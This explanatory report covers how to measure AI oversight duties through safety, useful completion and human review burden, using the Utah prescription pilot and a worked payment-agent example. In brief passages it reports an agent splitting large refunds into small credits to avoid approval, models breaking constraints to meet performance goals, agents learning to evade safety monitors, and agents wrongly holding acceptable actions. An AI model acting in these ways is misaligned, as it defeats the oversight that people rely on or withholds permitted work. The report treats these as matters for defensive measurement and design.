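# Measuring AI governance requirements by task outcomes: safety, useful completion and review burden

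## What the rules ask for and what can be observed

AI governance covers the laws, standards, contracts and company policies that set how organisations may build and use AI systems. Much of it comes down to requiring that a system be safe, do its job and be overseen by people. Measuring these requirements by task outcomes means recording, for each task the system took on, whether harm occurred, whether the user got usable work and how much human checking it took. This approach matters most for AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps on their own, such as editing files or making payments, because an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has checked it.

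A prescription programme in Utah illustrates the difficulty. In January 2026 the state began letting a company, Doctronic, use an AI system to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the patient confirms their identity on a website and answers a chatbot's questions about prescriptions and medical history. The system then looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a doctor.

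Whether that system is under effective human oversight depends on when it is assessed. According to the pharmacy-benefits company Healthesystems, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy gets it for the first 250 patients, and after the pharmacy gets it for the next 1,000. Fortune (2026) gave the threshold as 250 renewals per category of medication, followed by review of 10% of later interactions. Each of these counts as human oversight in the ordinary sense. But a review beforehand can stop a bad renewal, a review afterwards finds it when the patient may already have taken the pills, and a 10% sample misses most bad renewals.

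Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system sent the other 28% of cases to a physician, according to TechTarget. Physicians therefore disputed a recommended renewal in roughly 6 or 7 of every 100 cases. If the same rates held once physicians reviewed only a random tenth of the AI's renewals, they would see about 35 of every 100 cases instead of all of them, and they would miss about six renewals they would have disputed. Whether the reduced review burden justifies missing those disputes depends on what they were about, and the agreement rate does not distinguish a minor disagreement about the length of supply from a dangerous drug combination. The sample was also small and the reviewers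 were the company's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

Utah's medical licensing board asked for the programme to be suspended. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the state's AI office replied that physicians review every recommendation in the first phase and that the system may not handle controlled substances, change treatment plans or start new prescriptions. The reply describes a procedure and limits but gives no count of harmful renewals stopped or let through. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered a more measurable question, whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, and compared the information available to the AI with what clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. Errors need a similar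 comparison, because the share of dangerous renewals that the AI and its reviewers miss means little without the same figure for an ordinary clinic.

### What the main texts demand

The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, the firms that develop a system or put their name to it, must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These are all abilities, so an overseer could have every one of them and still never catch an error, and an inspector could verify most of them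 without examining any decisions.

Article 14's only significant numerical requirement is that at least two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before an organisation acts on it. There is an exception for policing, migration and border control where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The article doesn't specify how many false matches the reviewers should catch.

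The Act comes closer to measurement in its rules on risk management. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article specifies neither the metrics nor the thresholds, so providers must choose them. The accuracy rule is similarly unspecific. The European Commission's *Article 15* page calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. But providers must declare the accuracy level and its metric in the instructions for use. Article 14 has no matching duty for oversight. A hospital buying a high-risk system will therefore learn how accurate it is, but may not learn how often the person supervising it notices its errors.

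These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The change has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The stated reasons for the delay include the late arrival of technical standards, which might have put a number on a word like "appropriate", and the slow creation of national authorities. The regulation also withdrew the Commission's power to impose a single template for monitoring systems after sale. Guidance with a voluntary template is due instead by 2 September 2027. Firms can therefore fit monitoring more freely to their own organisation,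 but their figures will probably be harder to compare.

In the United States the main reference is a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is revising it. Under the "measure" function in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations that follow the framework test a system under conditions similar to those of its deployment, monitor it in production, and show that the remaining risk does not exceed their risk tolerance, which they set themselves. The framework also has them define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, again without setting a rate or a target. Its provision that organisations should document the risks they will not or cannot measure deserves wider copying, because it lets readers distinguish a risk that was measured and not found from one that was not measured.

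Singapore's guidance for agents is also voluntary, but much more specific about what to observe. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends testing whether an agent completes its task accurately and follows policy, including seeking human approval when it should. It also suggests tracking how often human approvers reject or modify an agent's action (the override rate) and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may signal rubber-stamping, and quick responses may signal fatigue or over-reliance.

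Both signals are ambiguous, though. Reviewers also rarely override an agent that is rarely wrong, and they answer quickly when the case is easy. The Utah physicians disagreed with 9% of recommendations, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the other 91% were sound or whether some were approved without careful review. Distinguishing the two requires cases where the right answer is known in advance, such as a planted test, which is a deliberate error inserted among the reviewer's normal cases.

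Of these texts, the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's standard for government agencies comes closest to requiring several outcomes at once. Its *Statement 12* requires agencies to select multiple complementary metrics because a single one "could lead to false confidence". The suggested measures include the likelihood of harmful outputs, productivity, total time or effort per task, and the number of human interventions. Agencies must also assess and document the trade-offs, such as whether missing a cyberattack would be worse than wrongly flagging a legitimate user as a threat. The standard sets no thresholds either, but an agency that complied with it would at least have data it could use to set some.

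Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that the EU, NIST and OECD texts risk turning loose and inconsistent ideas of "human oversight" into rules, and that the AI Act presents oversight as effective without evidence or clear requirements. Loose wording can be justified, since a single error threshold is unlikely to suit both a hiring tool and a tool that reads brain scans. But someone still has to choose a threshold for each system and check whether the system meets it.

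### Safety, useful completion and review burden

An organisation can measure safety on a single task by recording violation attempts and realised violations separately. A violation attempt occurs when the system selects an action that the rule forbids, whether or not the action takes effect. A realised violation is a forbidden action that does take effect. Suppose Utah's system recommends renewing a drug that a patient must no longer take. If a physician stops the renewal, the task has a violation attempt but no realised violation, and the difference between the two counts measures what the physician contributed. An organisation that records only realised violations cannot tell whether the system rarely attempts them or a reviewer stops them.

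Useful completion means that the task is done to the standard its user needs, with no realised violation. In a trial that IMDA describes, Google and Singaporean agencies had an agent help with applications for social assistance, and tested whether it would leave out personal details that the application did not need. The agent included them in a significant number of cases, sometimes because it treated everything it had received as required. A form filled in that way may look finished to the applicant, but it would not count as a useful completion under a rule against passing on unnecessary personal data.

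Review burden is the human effort that oversight takes, which depends on how many items people must check and how long each check takes. One goal of the Utah pilot is to lighten clinicians' workload. In its first phase, a physician reviewed every case, so the number of reviews had not fallen, though the time per case may have.

A system can easily score perfectly on safety, useful completion or review burden if the other two are ignored. A system that refuses every request commits no violations but is useless. One that asks permission for everything may be safe and get the work done, but only because its reviewer is doing most of it. A system that nobody reviews has no review burden. Reports of success often cover just one of the three measures. IMDA's framework includes a case study of a tool for answering security questionnaires, which cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at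 a financial institution in Hong Kong. The case study describes several checks on accuracy, but doesn't report how many answers were wrong or how long staff spent looking for errors.

The academic definition of effective oversight also emphasizes safety. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harms from the system less likely and less severe. By that definition alone, a supervisor who blocked everything would be fully effective. The paper partly addresses this problem. In its most demanding form of effectiveness, people intervene on wrong outputs and leave good ones alone, so that person and machine together do better than either would separately. For a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, the paper lists delayed diagnosis and unnecessary treatment as risks, along with missed findings. In medicine, failing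 to finish the task is often itself a harm. But a tool that drafts marketing copy can fail to finish the task without harming anyone, so completion has to be measured separately.

### Who checks, and when

An oversight arrangement determines which actions or results are checked, when, and by whom or what. The strictest common version requires a person to approve each action. This can prevent harm outright, but it requires the most attention and can lead to approval fatigue, where reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up. Most organisations therefore require approval only for certain steps, and IMDA suggests high-stakes, irreversible or unusual ones. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of the framework's examples, reads files freely but must ask before editing them, and the user's permission lasts for the session. Permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project,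 but the agent must ask again if a later command looks suspicious. Remembering permissions reduces interruptions, but it also gives the user fewer chances to catch a problem.

A person can instead watch the system work and interrupt it when something goes wrong. The review burden is then sustained attention, and the arrangement works only if the person notices the problem in time. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel-injector pumps, which run too fast for a person to supervise and are controlled by other means. Agents pose a similar problem because they act at machine speed and produce logs too long to read live, so organisations tend to rely on automatic alerts to direct the person's attention.

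Reviewing finished work is easier to schedule and suits reversible mistakes. The reviewer may check every result, as in Utah's second phase, or only a sample. Gaube and colleagues describe a slower variant in which overseers study results in aggregate, over days or weeks, and retrain or redesign the system when its performance drifts. This may protect later patients, but it doesn't help the one whose case revealed the problem. All such review depends on the reviewer being able to recognise an error from what the system produced.

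Fixed technical limits need no reviewer at the moment of action. *Recital 73* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" where appropriate. IMDA's framework describes a payroll agent from the company Terminal 3 that works this way. Before each monthly run, a human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those bounds. The agent's instructions cannot change that maximum, however persuasive they are. But these limits stop only what somebody thought to forbid, so a wrong payment that satisfies all of them will go through.

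Finally, an automated reviewer, a separate model or program, can approve or deny the agent's proposed actions and pass the hard cases to a person. The share of cases that reach a person is the escalation rate. Utah's 28% is a weaker kind of escalation rate, because the same system assesses the patient and decides whether the patient needs a doctor, so an error in the assessment may well carry over into that decision. A separate reviewer helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the agent. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) notes that leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, and warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

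Real deployments mix these arrangements. To reduce the burden on human approvers, Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, let its developers run coding agents in sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments where some commands need no approval. This in effect replaced some approvals with a technical limit. Deployers that combine arrangements must also decide what happens when one fails. IMDA suggests denying an action by default if the human supervisor is unreachable, which protects safety but stops the work.

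### What different kinds of evidence can support

To choose among these arrangements, an organisation needs to know how each one affects all three outcomes, but no single method measures all three well. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate what follows from assumed error rates and review times. This helps them find which quantity matters most, but they have to get its actual value from another source. In simulated tests, an agent works in an artificial office or codebase where the designers know the right answers, so testers can count attempts, violations and completions exactly. They need to repeat each test many times because an agent's behaviour varies between runs, and success in an artificial office may not carry over to a real one.

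Researchers can test human reviewers by planting known errors among correct outputs and measuring how many the reviewers find. These experiments offer the most direct evidence on whether oversight works, but participants know they are in a study and may meet errors far more often than they would at work. Logs from deployed systems cover real work, but a logged approval shows only that someone clicked, so researchers have to infer whether that person read the request first. Interviews can fill in some of that, but they depend on people's memory and candour.

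Incident reports show that a failure can happen and often how it happened. They rarely include the number of similar tasks that went well, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Field trials can, if they compare cases handled with and without the AI and track what happened to the patient or passenger. The Utah figures come from the field but not from this kind of trial. They record whether a physician agreed with the AI, which does not rule out that both were wrong.

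## How a requirement becomes a measured outcome

To measure whether it meets a duty, an organisation first has to decide which event would breach or satisfy the duty, what record would show that event, which cases to count it against, what rate is acceptable, and how many cases would support a claim to have met that rate. In an invented example, a company's AI agent updates the bank details the company uses to pay its suppliers. Fraudsters sometimes pose as suppliers and ask for payments to go to a new account, so company policy demands "effective human oversight of payment changes". That wording doesn't specify which events would be breaches, so nobody can count them.

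### From duty to record

The company can make the duty countable by defining a forbidden event, in which the agent changes an account before the supplier has confirmed the new details through a phone number already on file. It can also define a required event, such as sending every change above a set amount to a member of staff. Both events cover less than the policy does. For example, a fraudster who has taken over the supplier's phone line would pass the phone check, and the company would record no breach.

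Some duties cannot be reduced to an event. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) offers four questions for sorting duties. Can the system observe the relevant event before or as it happens? Is the rule clear enough for software to apply? Is there time to intervene without defeating the task? If prevention fails, can someone reconstruct what happened from the records? A rule that meets the first three conditions is a candidate for automatic enforcement while the agent works. If it fails one of them but good records exist, auditors can check compliance afterwards. In the paper's example of a purchasing agent, software can enforce a rule that only approved vendors receive orders by checking each order against a list. A rule that supplier rankings be fair and open to challenge needs periodic audits and human judgement, because people disagree about what fairness requires.

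The record has to connect the rule to the action. For any action with consequences outside the agent, Koch and Wellbrock would log whose authority the agent acted on, the version of the rule that applied and the resulting decision, the state of the data at that moment, the exact action proposed, any approval or exception, and an identifier for the result, such as an order number. The payment company would therefore keep the old and new account numbers, the supplier's confirmation and the name of whoever approved the change. Without the name, it could show that somebody clicked "approve" but not that this person had the authority to do so. It would also need the state of the data to tell a bad decision from a good one based on an outdated supplier list.

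Koch and Wellbrock derived their questions from 24 sources and illustrated them with an invented scenario. They did not test whether different people would sort the same duties the same way, and leave that to later work.

### What to count

Suppose the company's agent handles 1,000 payment changes. In 40 of them, it attempts a violation by trying to make the change without the supplier's confirmation. The company's controls stop 36 of these attempts, and 4 take effect. The agent finishes 20 of the 36 stopped tasks properly and leaves the other 16 unfinished. Another 50 tasks fail for other reasons, such as a missing form. That leaves 1,000 − 4 − 16 − 50 = 930 useful completions. Staff check 150 cases at three minutes each, which takes 7.5 hours.

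| Measure | How to calculate it | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Violation-attempt rate | Tasks with an attempt ÷ all tasks | 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4% |
| Realised-violation rate | Tasks in which a forbidden action took effect ÷ all tasks | 4 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4% |
| Missed-danger rate | Attempts that took effect ÷ all attempts | 4 ÷ 40 = 10% |
| Useful completion rate | Tasks finished properly with no realised violation ÷ all tasks | 930 ÷ 1,000 = 93% |
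| Safe recovery rate | Stopped tasks later finished properly ÷ all stopped tasks | 20 ÷ 36 = 56% |
| Escalation rate | Cases sent to a person ÷ all cases | 150 ÷ 1,000 = 15% |
| Review burden | Cases checked × time per case | 150 × 3 minutes = 7.5 hours |
| False-alarm rate | Acceptable actions needlessly blocked or sent to a person ÷ all acceptable actions | Needs case-level data |
| Review success rate | Reviewed cases that end correctly ÷ all reviewed cases | Needs case-level data |

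*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) uses the same distinction between attempted and realised violations, and calls a useful completion a "compliant completion". The paper's experiment shows why attempts are worth counting. An agent had to decide whether to hand a confidential file to an outside specialist, and two arrangements ended with no realised violations in 384 runs each. Under detailed written rules, the agent never attempted a violation. Under a software guard, it attempted violations in 51 runs; the guard blocked them all, and the agent then finished 44 of those runs properly. The second arrangement therefore depends on the guard working every time.

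It also matters whether runs or attempts are counted. In the same experiment, 46 runs with a weaker guard contained an attempt. The guard blocked an attempt in 32 of them and let a violation through in 22. These counts overlap because in 8 runs the agent tried again after a block and succeeded. The payment example avoids this overlap by assuming at most one attempt per task.

The company needs the outcome of each reviewed case to fill in the last two rows of the table. Suppose that staff saw all 36 stopped attempts and none of the 4 that took effect, and that the controls blocked no acceptable change outright. Staff must also have checked 114 acceptable changes, so the false-alarm rate is at most 114 ÷ 960, or about 12%. It is lower if policy required some of those checks anyway. If all 114 acceptable changes went through, the review success rate is 100% if "correctly" only means stopping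 a violation, but 89% if the agent also has to finish the task.

### Choosing the denominator

The same four realised violations produce a rate of 0.4% or 10%, depending on whether the company divides by tasks or by attempts. The 0.4% describes what happened to suppliers' money, but the 10% is the better guide to what would happen under attack because it measures how often the controls fail to stop an attempt. If attempts doubled and the controls stayed equally good, the company should expect eight realised violations.

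The choice of denominator can also make an agent that achieves little look safer than it is. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on business websites and attached rules to each task. One agent completed almost as many tasks within the rules as it completed overall, but only because it seldom got far enough for the rules to apply. The benchmark's "risk ratio" has a related weakness because it divides violations by the number of rules attached to the tasks, including rules the agent never had a chance to break. A fairer denominator would be the number of times the agent could have broken a rule, though someone would have to define and log those occasions.

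Wrongly blocked actions raise the same problem. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines the false-deny rate as the share of blocked actions that should have gone ahead. Suppose that 12 of the payment company's 50 other failures were legitimate changes that the controls blocked by mistake. The controls then blocked 48 changes in all, and the false-deny rate is 12 ÷ 48, or 25%. As a share of the 960 acceptable changes, the same 12 mistakes amount to 1.25%.

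A higher escalation rate is not plainly better or worse than a lower one. Tallam recommends a target band, because too few escalations let consequential actions through without review and too many exhaust the reviewers. But a band treats all escalations alike. In healthcare, the Coalition for Health AI's (CHAI) *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* separates escalations that policy requires, escalations prompted by a reasonable safety concern or uncertainty, and rescues of tasks that the agent should have managed alone. It counts only the rescues as failures. The payment company's 15% escalation rate could therefore be healthy or poor, depending on the mix of these three types.

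### Completion under Policy

Levy and colleagues also proposed Completion under Policy, which combines safety and usefulness in one number. Each task scores C × N, where C is 1 if the agent completed the task, N is 1 if it broke no rule, and each is otherwise 0. An agent therefore gets credit only for completing a task without breaking a rule. The overall result is the average across tasks.

The payment company scores 93% if only realised violations count as broken rules. If stopped attempts also count, the 20 recovered tasks each score zero and the company's score falls to 91%. Anyone publishing the score should therefore say which version it is. A trivial breach and a ruinous one both produce a zero, so CHAI advises reporting violations by severity and type alongside the score.

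Serdar and Mertayak (2026), in *SteerBench-Work*, object that the metric cannot distinguish an agent that declined a task from one that crashed. They are right, and the distinction matters because a crash calls for a software fix, while a needless refusal calls for clearer rules or a better-calibrated model. Levy and colleagues are also right that excessive caution lowers the score. Serdar and Mertayak claim that the score never falls when an agent does less than it is allowed to, but by their own account an agent that declines an authorised task gets zero for it.

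A refusal can also be the right outcome. Suppose that 10 of the 16 stopped and unfinished payment changes were requested by fraudsters. The agent was right not to complete them, but they count against it unless the company defines success for those tasks as leaving the account unchanged. With that definition, useful completions would rise from 930 to 940. The simplest remedy is to record why each unfinished task ended (properly declined, wrongly declined, or failed) and publish those counts next to the combined score. Serdar and Mertayak's test similarly reports separate rates for wrongly holding acceptable actions and wrongly allowing dangerous ones.

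### Thresholds and sample sizes

No formula determines how many violations are acceptable. CHAI describes the figures in its framework as reference points that each organisation should adjust to its own patients and workflow, and it acknowledges that some are weak. For the share of callers who hang up on a scheduling agent, it notes that the study that had been cited for thresholds of 5% and 8% never measured hang-ups. It also warns against using 60% as a target on one safety test merely because no agent had scored higher. The best score so far may still be far too low for a hospital.

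The threshold should depend on whether people can undo the action. Tallam treats an executed payment as irreversible and would require a person's approval beforehand. A company could reasonably tolerate more errors in draft emails, which someone can still correct. The payment company would need to model the cost of extra review hours against the cost of violations before deciding whether to reduce its violations from four to two.

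Once the company has a threshold, it needs enough cases to show that it meets the threshold. If the true violation rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.3% and n at 1,000, that chance is about 5%. Seeing no violations in 1,000 tasks therefore rules out rates above roughly 0.3% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. When there are no violations, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tasks. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence, the company would need about 30,000 tasks with no violations.

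Abdullah X applies the same reasoning to the runs without violations, and puts the upper limit for 0 violations in 384 runs at about 0.99%. The shortcut gives 0.78% because it uses a one-sided limit, while the paper uses the upper end of a two-sided interval. With either method, zero violations in a test of that size is consistent with a true rate of several per thousand.

Small counts are also imprecise when they are not zero. With 4 realised violations in 1,000 tasks, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.0%. The missed-danger rate of 10% is less certain still because it rests on only 40 attempts, and its interval runs from about 3% to 24%. The company would need nearly 12,000 tasks under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a new arrangement had halved the realised-violation rate from 0.4% to 0.2%. Many organisations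 will never have that much data on a single type of task, so they will learn more from attempts and planted errors, which are more common than realised harm.

These calculations assume that tasks are independent, which is often unrealistic. Abdullah X's 384 runs per arrangement consist of 96 scenarios given to four models, so they contain less information than 384 unrelated cases would. At the payment company, one fraudster might send 30 similar requests, or a single software fault might cause a string of identical errors. An update to the model can also make earlier results a poor guide to later ones. Results vary even when the same test is repeated. CHAI cites research in which an agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers used. Levy and colleagues therefore also report the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of several runs.

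A more basic problem with the example is that a real company would not know that exactly four violations took effect. It would discover some when an unpaid supplier complained, and it might never discover others. The company could audit a random sample of 100 of the 850 changes that nobody reviewed, but if all four violations were among the 850, the sample would miss all of them about 61% of the time. The company's missed-danger rate would then appear to be zero.

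### Measuring the reviewer

Reviewers have limited time, and their performance can deteriorate well before a serious error gets through. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum workload per reviewer for each level of risk. To check whether reviewers are within that limit, it recommends tracking how long requests have been waiting, approvals per hour, the time spent on each item, the escalation rate, the override rate and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If the workload exceeds the limit, the report advises slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

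Suppose the payment company's 1,000 changes all arrive on one day. One reviewer can just finish the 150 checks in 7.5 hours. If volume rises by a fifth, there are 180 checks, and the reviewer must work nine hours, let the queue grow or cut each check to two and a half minutes. The company could tell which of these happened from queue age and time per item, but not from a total of "180 cases reviewed".

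The override rate is harder to interpret, partly because it depends on the reviewer's role. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a required sign-off to a gate, because nothing takes effect without it, and a power to intervene to a switch, because the system continues unless the person acts. When a supervisor with a switch watches closely and rightly leaves the system alone, no output changes, so the logs look the same as if the supervisor were absent. Baum and Laux regard this kind of supervision as a large part of effective oversight.

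Planted tests can separate the two. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting invented failures, outputs known to be bad, or replays of near misses into the approval queue. For replays of real cases, experts first take plenty of time to establish the right answer, and the organisation then compares it with what reviewers decide under a normal workload. The difference indicates how many errors reviewers miss because of that workload. The payment company would also have to ensure that a planted change cannot send money if the reviewer approves it.

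A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers clues until there is enough evidence to intervene. In such tasks, a reviewer can catch more errors either by telling good cases from bad more accurately or by rejecting more of everything. Planted tests therefore need to include acceptable cases. They also need enough planted errors to give a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Tests of any size cover only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant.

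When several agents hand work to one another, a reviewer may approve the final step without understanding how the agents reached it. Reid and colleagues would test for this by asking reviewers to reconstruct finished workflows, then measuring how accurate the reconstructions are, how long they take and which handoffs they omit. Reconstruction takes far longer than a planted test, so it suits an occasional sample.

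### Where the measures can mislead

People may disagree about what counts as harm, and the definition they choose can change the numbers considerably. If the payment agent skips the confirmation but the new account is genuine, it has broken the rule without causing a loss. If a dishonest employee of the supplier confirms a false account, the supplier loses money even though nobody broke the rule. A company that counts breaches would classify both cases differently from one that counts losses.

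Serdar and Mertayak provide a rare measurement of how much such choices matter. Their test has 106 workplace scenarios, each labelled for whether the agent should proceed or hold. Three human raters also labelled the scenarios, and their majority verdict matched the official label in 87.7% of cases. Agreement among the raters was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Serdar and Mertayak rescored the models against the raters' majority, the share of acceptable actions wrongly held rose from 28.1% to 41.1%, while the share of unsafe actions wrongly allowed fell from 1.0% to 0.36%. The models erred towards caution under both sets of labels, so that conclusion is fairly robust. But a requirement that agents wrongly hold no more than 30% of acceptable actions would have been met under the official labels and missed under the raters' labels. Three AI models that labelled the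 scenarios agreed much more closely than the human raters, at 0.94, but they may share blind spots, and a company that replaced its human raters with models could miss real disagreement.

A measure can also miss the purpose of the duty. Agents should ask for consent so that a person can make an informed decision. ST-WebAgentBench checks whether the agent's message to the user is similar enough to a required template, and its simulated user then approves automatically. This is a sensible way to test whether agents ask at all, but an agent could pass with a request that no real person would understand, and the test doesn't measure whether anyone was able to refuse.

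Targets make this worse because people and systems adapt to them. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. If a minimum time per item is set, reviewers might just leave the window open. Managers at the payment company could cut the escalation rate from 15% to 10% without improving the agent, by raising the amount above which a change needs review. Agents can get around thresholds too. Tallam describes a customer service agent that needs approval for large refunds but could achieve the same result through a series of small credits. Tallam's solution is to attach the approval to the effect (giving money to a customer), whichever tool the agent uses. CHAI cites a test in which some models frequently broke constraints while pursuing performance goals. Reid and colleagues advise keeping safety monitors' scores out of any reward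 used to train the agents, so that the agents don't learn to evade the monitors.

Some duties, including accountability, are hard to count however carefully an organisation designs the measure. A company can count the share of actions it can trace to a named owner, and Reid and colleagues list the common reasons why tracing fails, such as several people sharing one account. But having a named owner for every action does not show that those people had the power to prevent harm or will answer for it. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system and, by writing down who was supposed to do what, found that two people had formal oversight duties and that each might leave the responsibility to the other. If both had signed every decision, a count of signatures would have shown perfect compliance despite this problem.

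*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) explains part of the difficulty. Its conditions for effective oversight include causal power (being able to change what the system does), epistemic access (understanding enough to know when to do so) and self-control. These conditions apply to a person, so a log of events provides only indirect evidence of them. Planted tests provide useful evidence of understanding, but much less evidence of whether an employee would dare to stop a profitable system.

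### Can anyone test compliance with oversight duties?

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum doubt that there is an easy way to test compliance with duties such as those in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. They describe methods ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. It takes little effort to use, but like Article 14 itself, it does not show how many errors the overseer catches. The list could also grow indefinitely, for example with items on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

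An experiment would measure whether overseers who monitor the system for a set time notice errors and correctly override them. This tests effectiveness directly, but it requires people trained in such studies, and a reliable conclusion often takes several studies. Results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, since a software update or staff change could make the results out of date.

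Langer and colleagues see further problems with both methods. Some duties have no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Other duties concern states of mind that are hard to test, such as whether an overseer understands a system's limits. Without concrete standards, small firms may avoid AI because they cannot tell whether they comply. Almost any arrangement could also pass as compliant, because an organisation could always argue in hindsight that its form of oversight was the best available. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result.

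This position paper presents no new data, but its reasoning is persuasive, especially on cost and context. However, its rule for when to run experiments seems too weak. A checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong. For example, an overseer could pass by having the certificate and the stop button, yet approve everything. It would be safer to run at least a few planted tests wherever a missed error could do serious harm, whatever the checklist result.

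The case for measuring anyway is strongest for duties that involve a clear event. For example, a company can check its records to see whether a supplier confirmed a bank account before the agent changed it, and can count the exceptions without having to infer what the overseer was thinking. Planting tests in the ordinary queue also costs much less than running a separate experiment, and it measures the company's own reviewers under their actual workload. Dependence on context is then less of an objection, because the company does not need its result to apply anywhere else. A regulator comparing several companies would still face that problem.

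Measurement is also the best available answer to the worry about hindsight. Before launch, the payment company could commit to pausing the agent if more than five unconfirmed changes take effect in any 1,000, or if reviewers catch fewer than 80% of planted errors over a quarter. These numbers would be partly arbitrary, and the company might have to revise them. But an auditor could check whether the company kept to them, and if it redefined success after an incident, there would be a record of the change.

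## Models of the trade-off between safety, completion and review

An organisation that has set a target for its AI system must also decide how much of the system's work people should check to meet that target. Mathematical models show how that amount depends on the system, the reviewers and how rare errors are. The simplest models assume a reviewer who is always available, never tires and gets a fixed share of cases right. In models with more realistic reviewers, sending more cases for review can make the outcome worse.

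### Accepting some results and reviewing the rest

Many oversight arrangements use a threshold. The system finishes a case and gives some signal of how likely the result is to be right, such as a stated confidence of 85%. If the signal reaches the threshold, the organisation accepts the result without review. Otherwise a person takes over the case. The share of cases that end correctly, or reliability, is

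R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the success rate among those cases, and h is the review success rate.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases. The organisation accepts 700 results, of which 77% are right, and reviewers get 90% of the other 300 right. That makes 539 + 270 = 809 correct results, or 80.9%. If reviewers get only 80% of those 300 right, the total falls to 779, or 77.9%, although the system has not changed.

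The benefit depends on the signal as well as the reviewers. Suppose the system would have got 725 of the 1,000 cases right on its own. It got 539 of the accepted cases right, so it would have got 186 of the other 300 right, or 62%. The threshold therefore sent reviewers the cases the system was more likely to get wrong. If the organisation had picked 300 cases at random for review, it would have got 77.8% of all cases right instead of 80.9%.

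The review success rate doesn't show how many errors reviewers must correct. With the same numbers, reviewers who approve every output will get 62% of their cases right, but reliability drops to 72.5%, the system's reliability without review. To reach 90% reliability without making any correct results wrong, reviewers must correct 84 of the 114 wrong ones, or about 74%.

Reviewers may find it difficult to catch a system's errors if the same cases confuse both. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) identifies correlated errors as the most dangerous situation, for instance when people defer uncritically to a wrong output. If a system and a reviewer each miss 10% of hazards, together they miss 1% when their errors are independent, but 10% when they miss the same hazards, so the second check adds nothing. The paper therefore recommends measuring the pair's combined detection rate.

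Researchers have long studied threshold rules as selective prediction, in which a system answers some cases and abstains on the rest. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the optimal rule for abstaining to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. In selective prediction, the decision depends only on how likely the system is to be wrong. In a later approach, learning to defer, it also depends on who would handle the case instead. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which developers train a gate to assign each case to the system or a person, and count an error whenever the one chosen is wrong. If the system has a 60% chance of being right and the person only 55%, the gate should leave the case with the system. A confidence threshold of 70% would send it to the person and make an error more likely.

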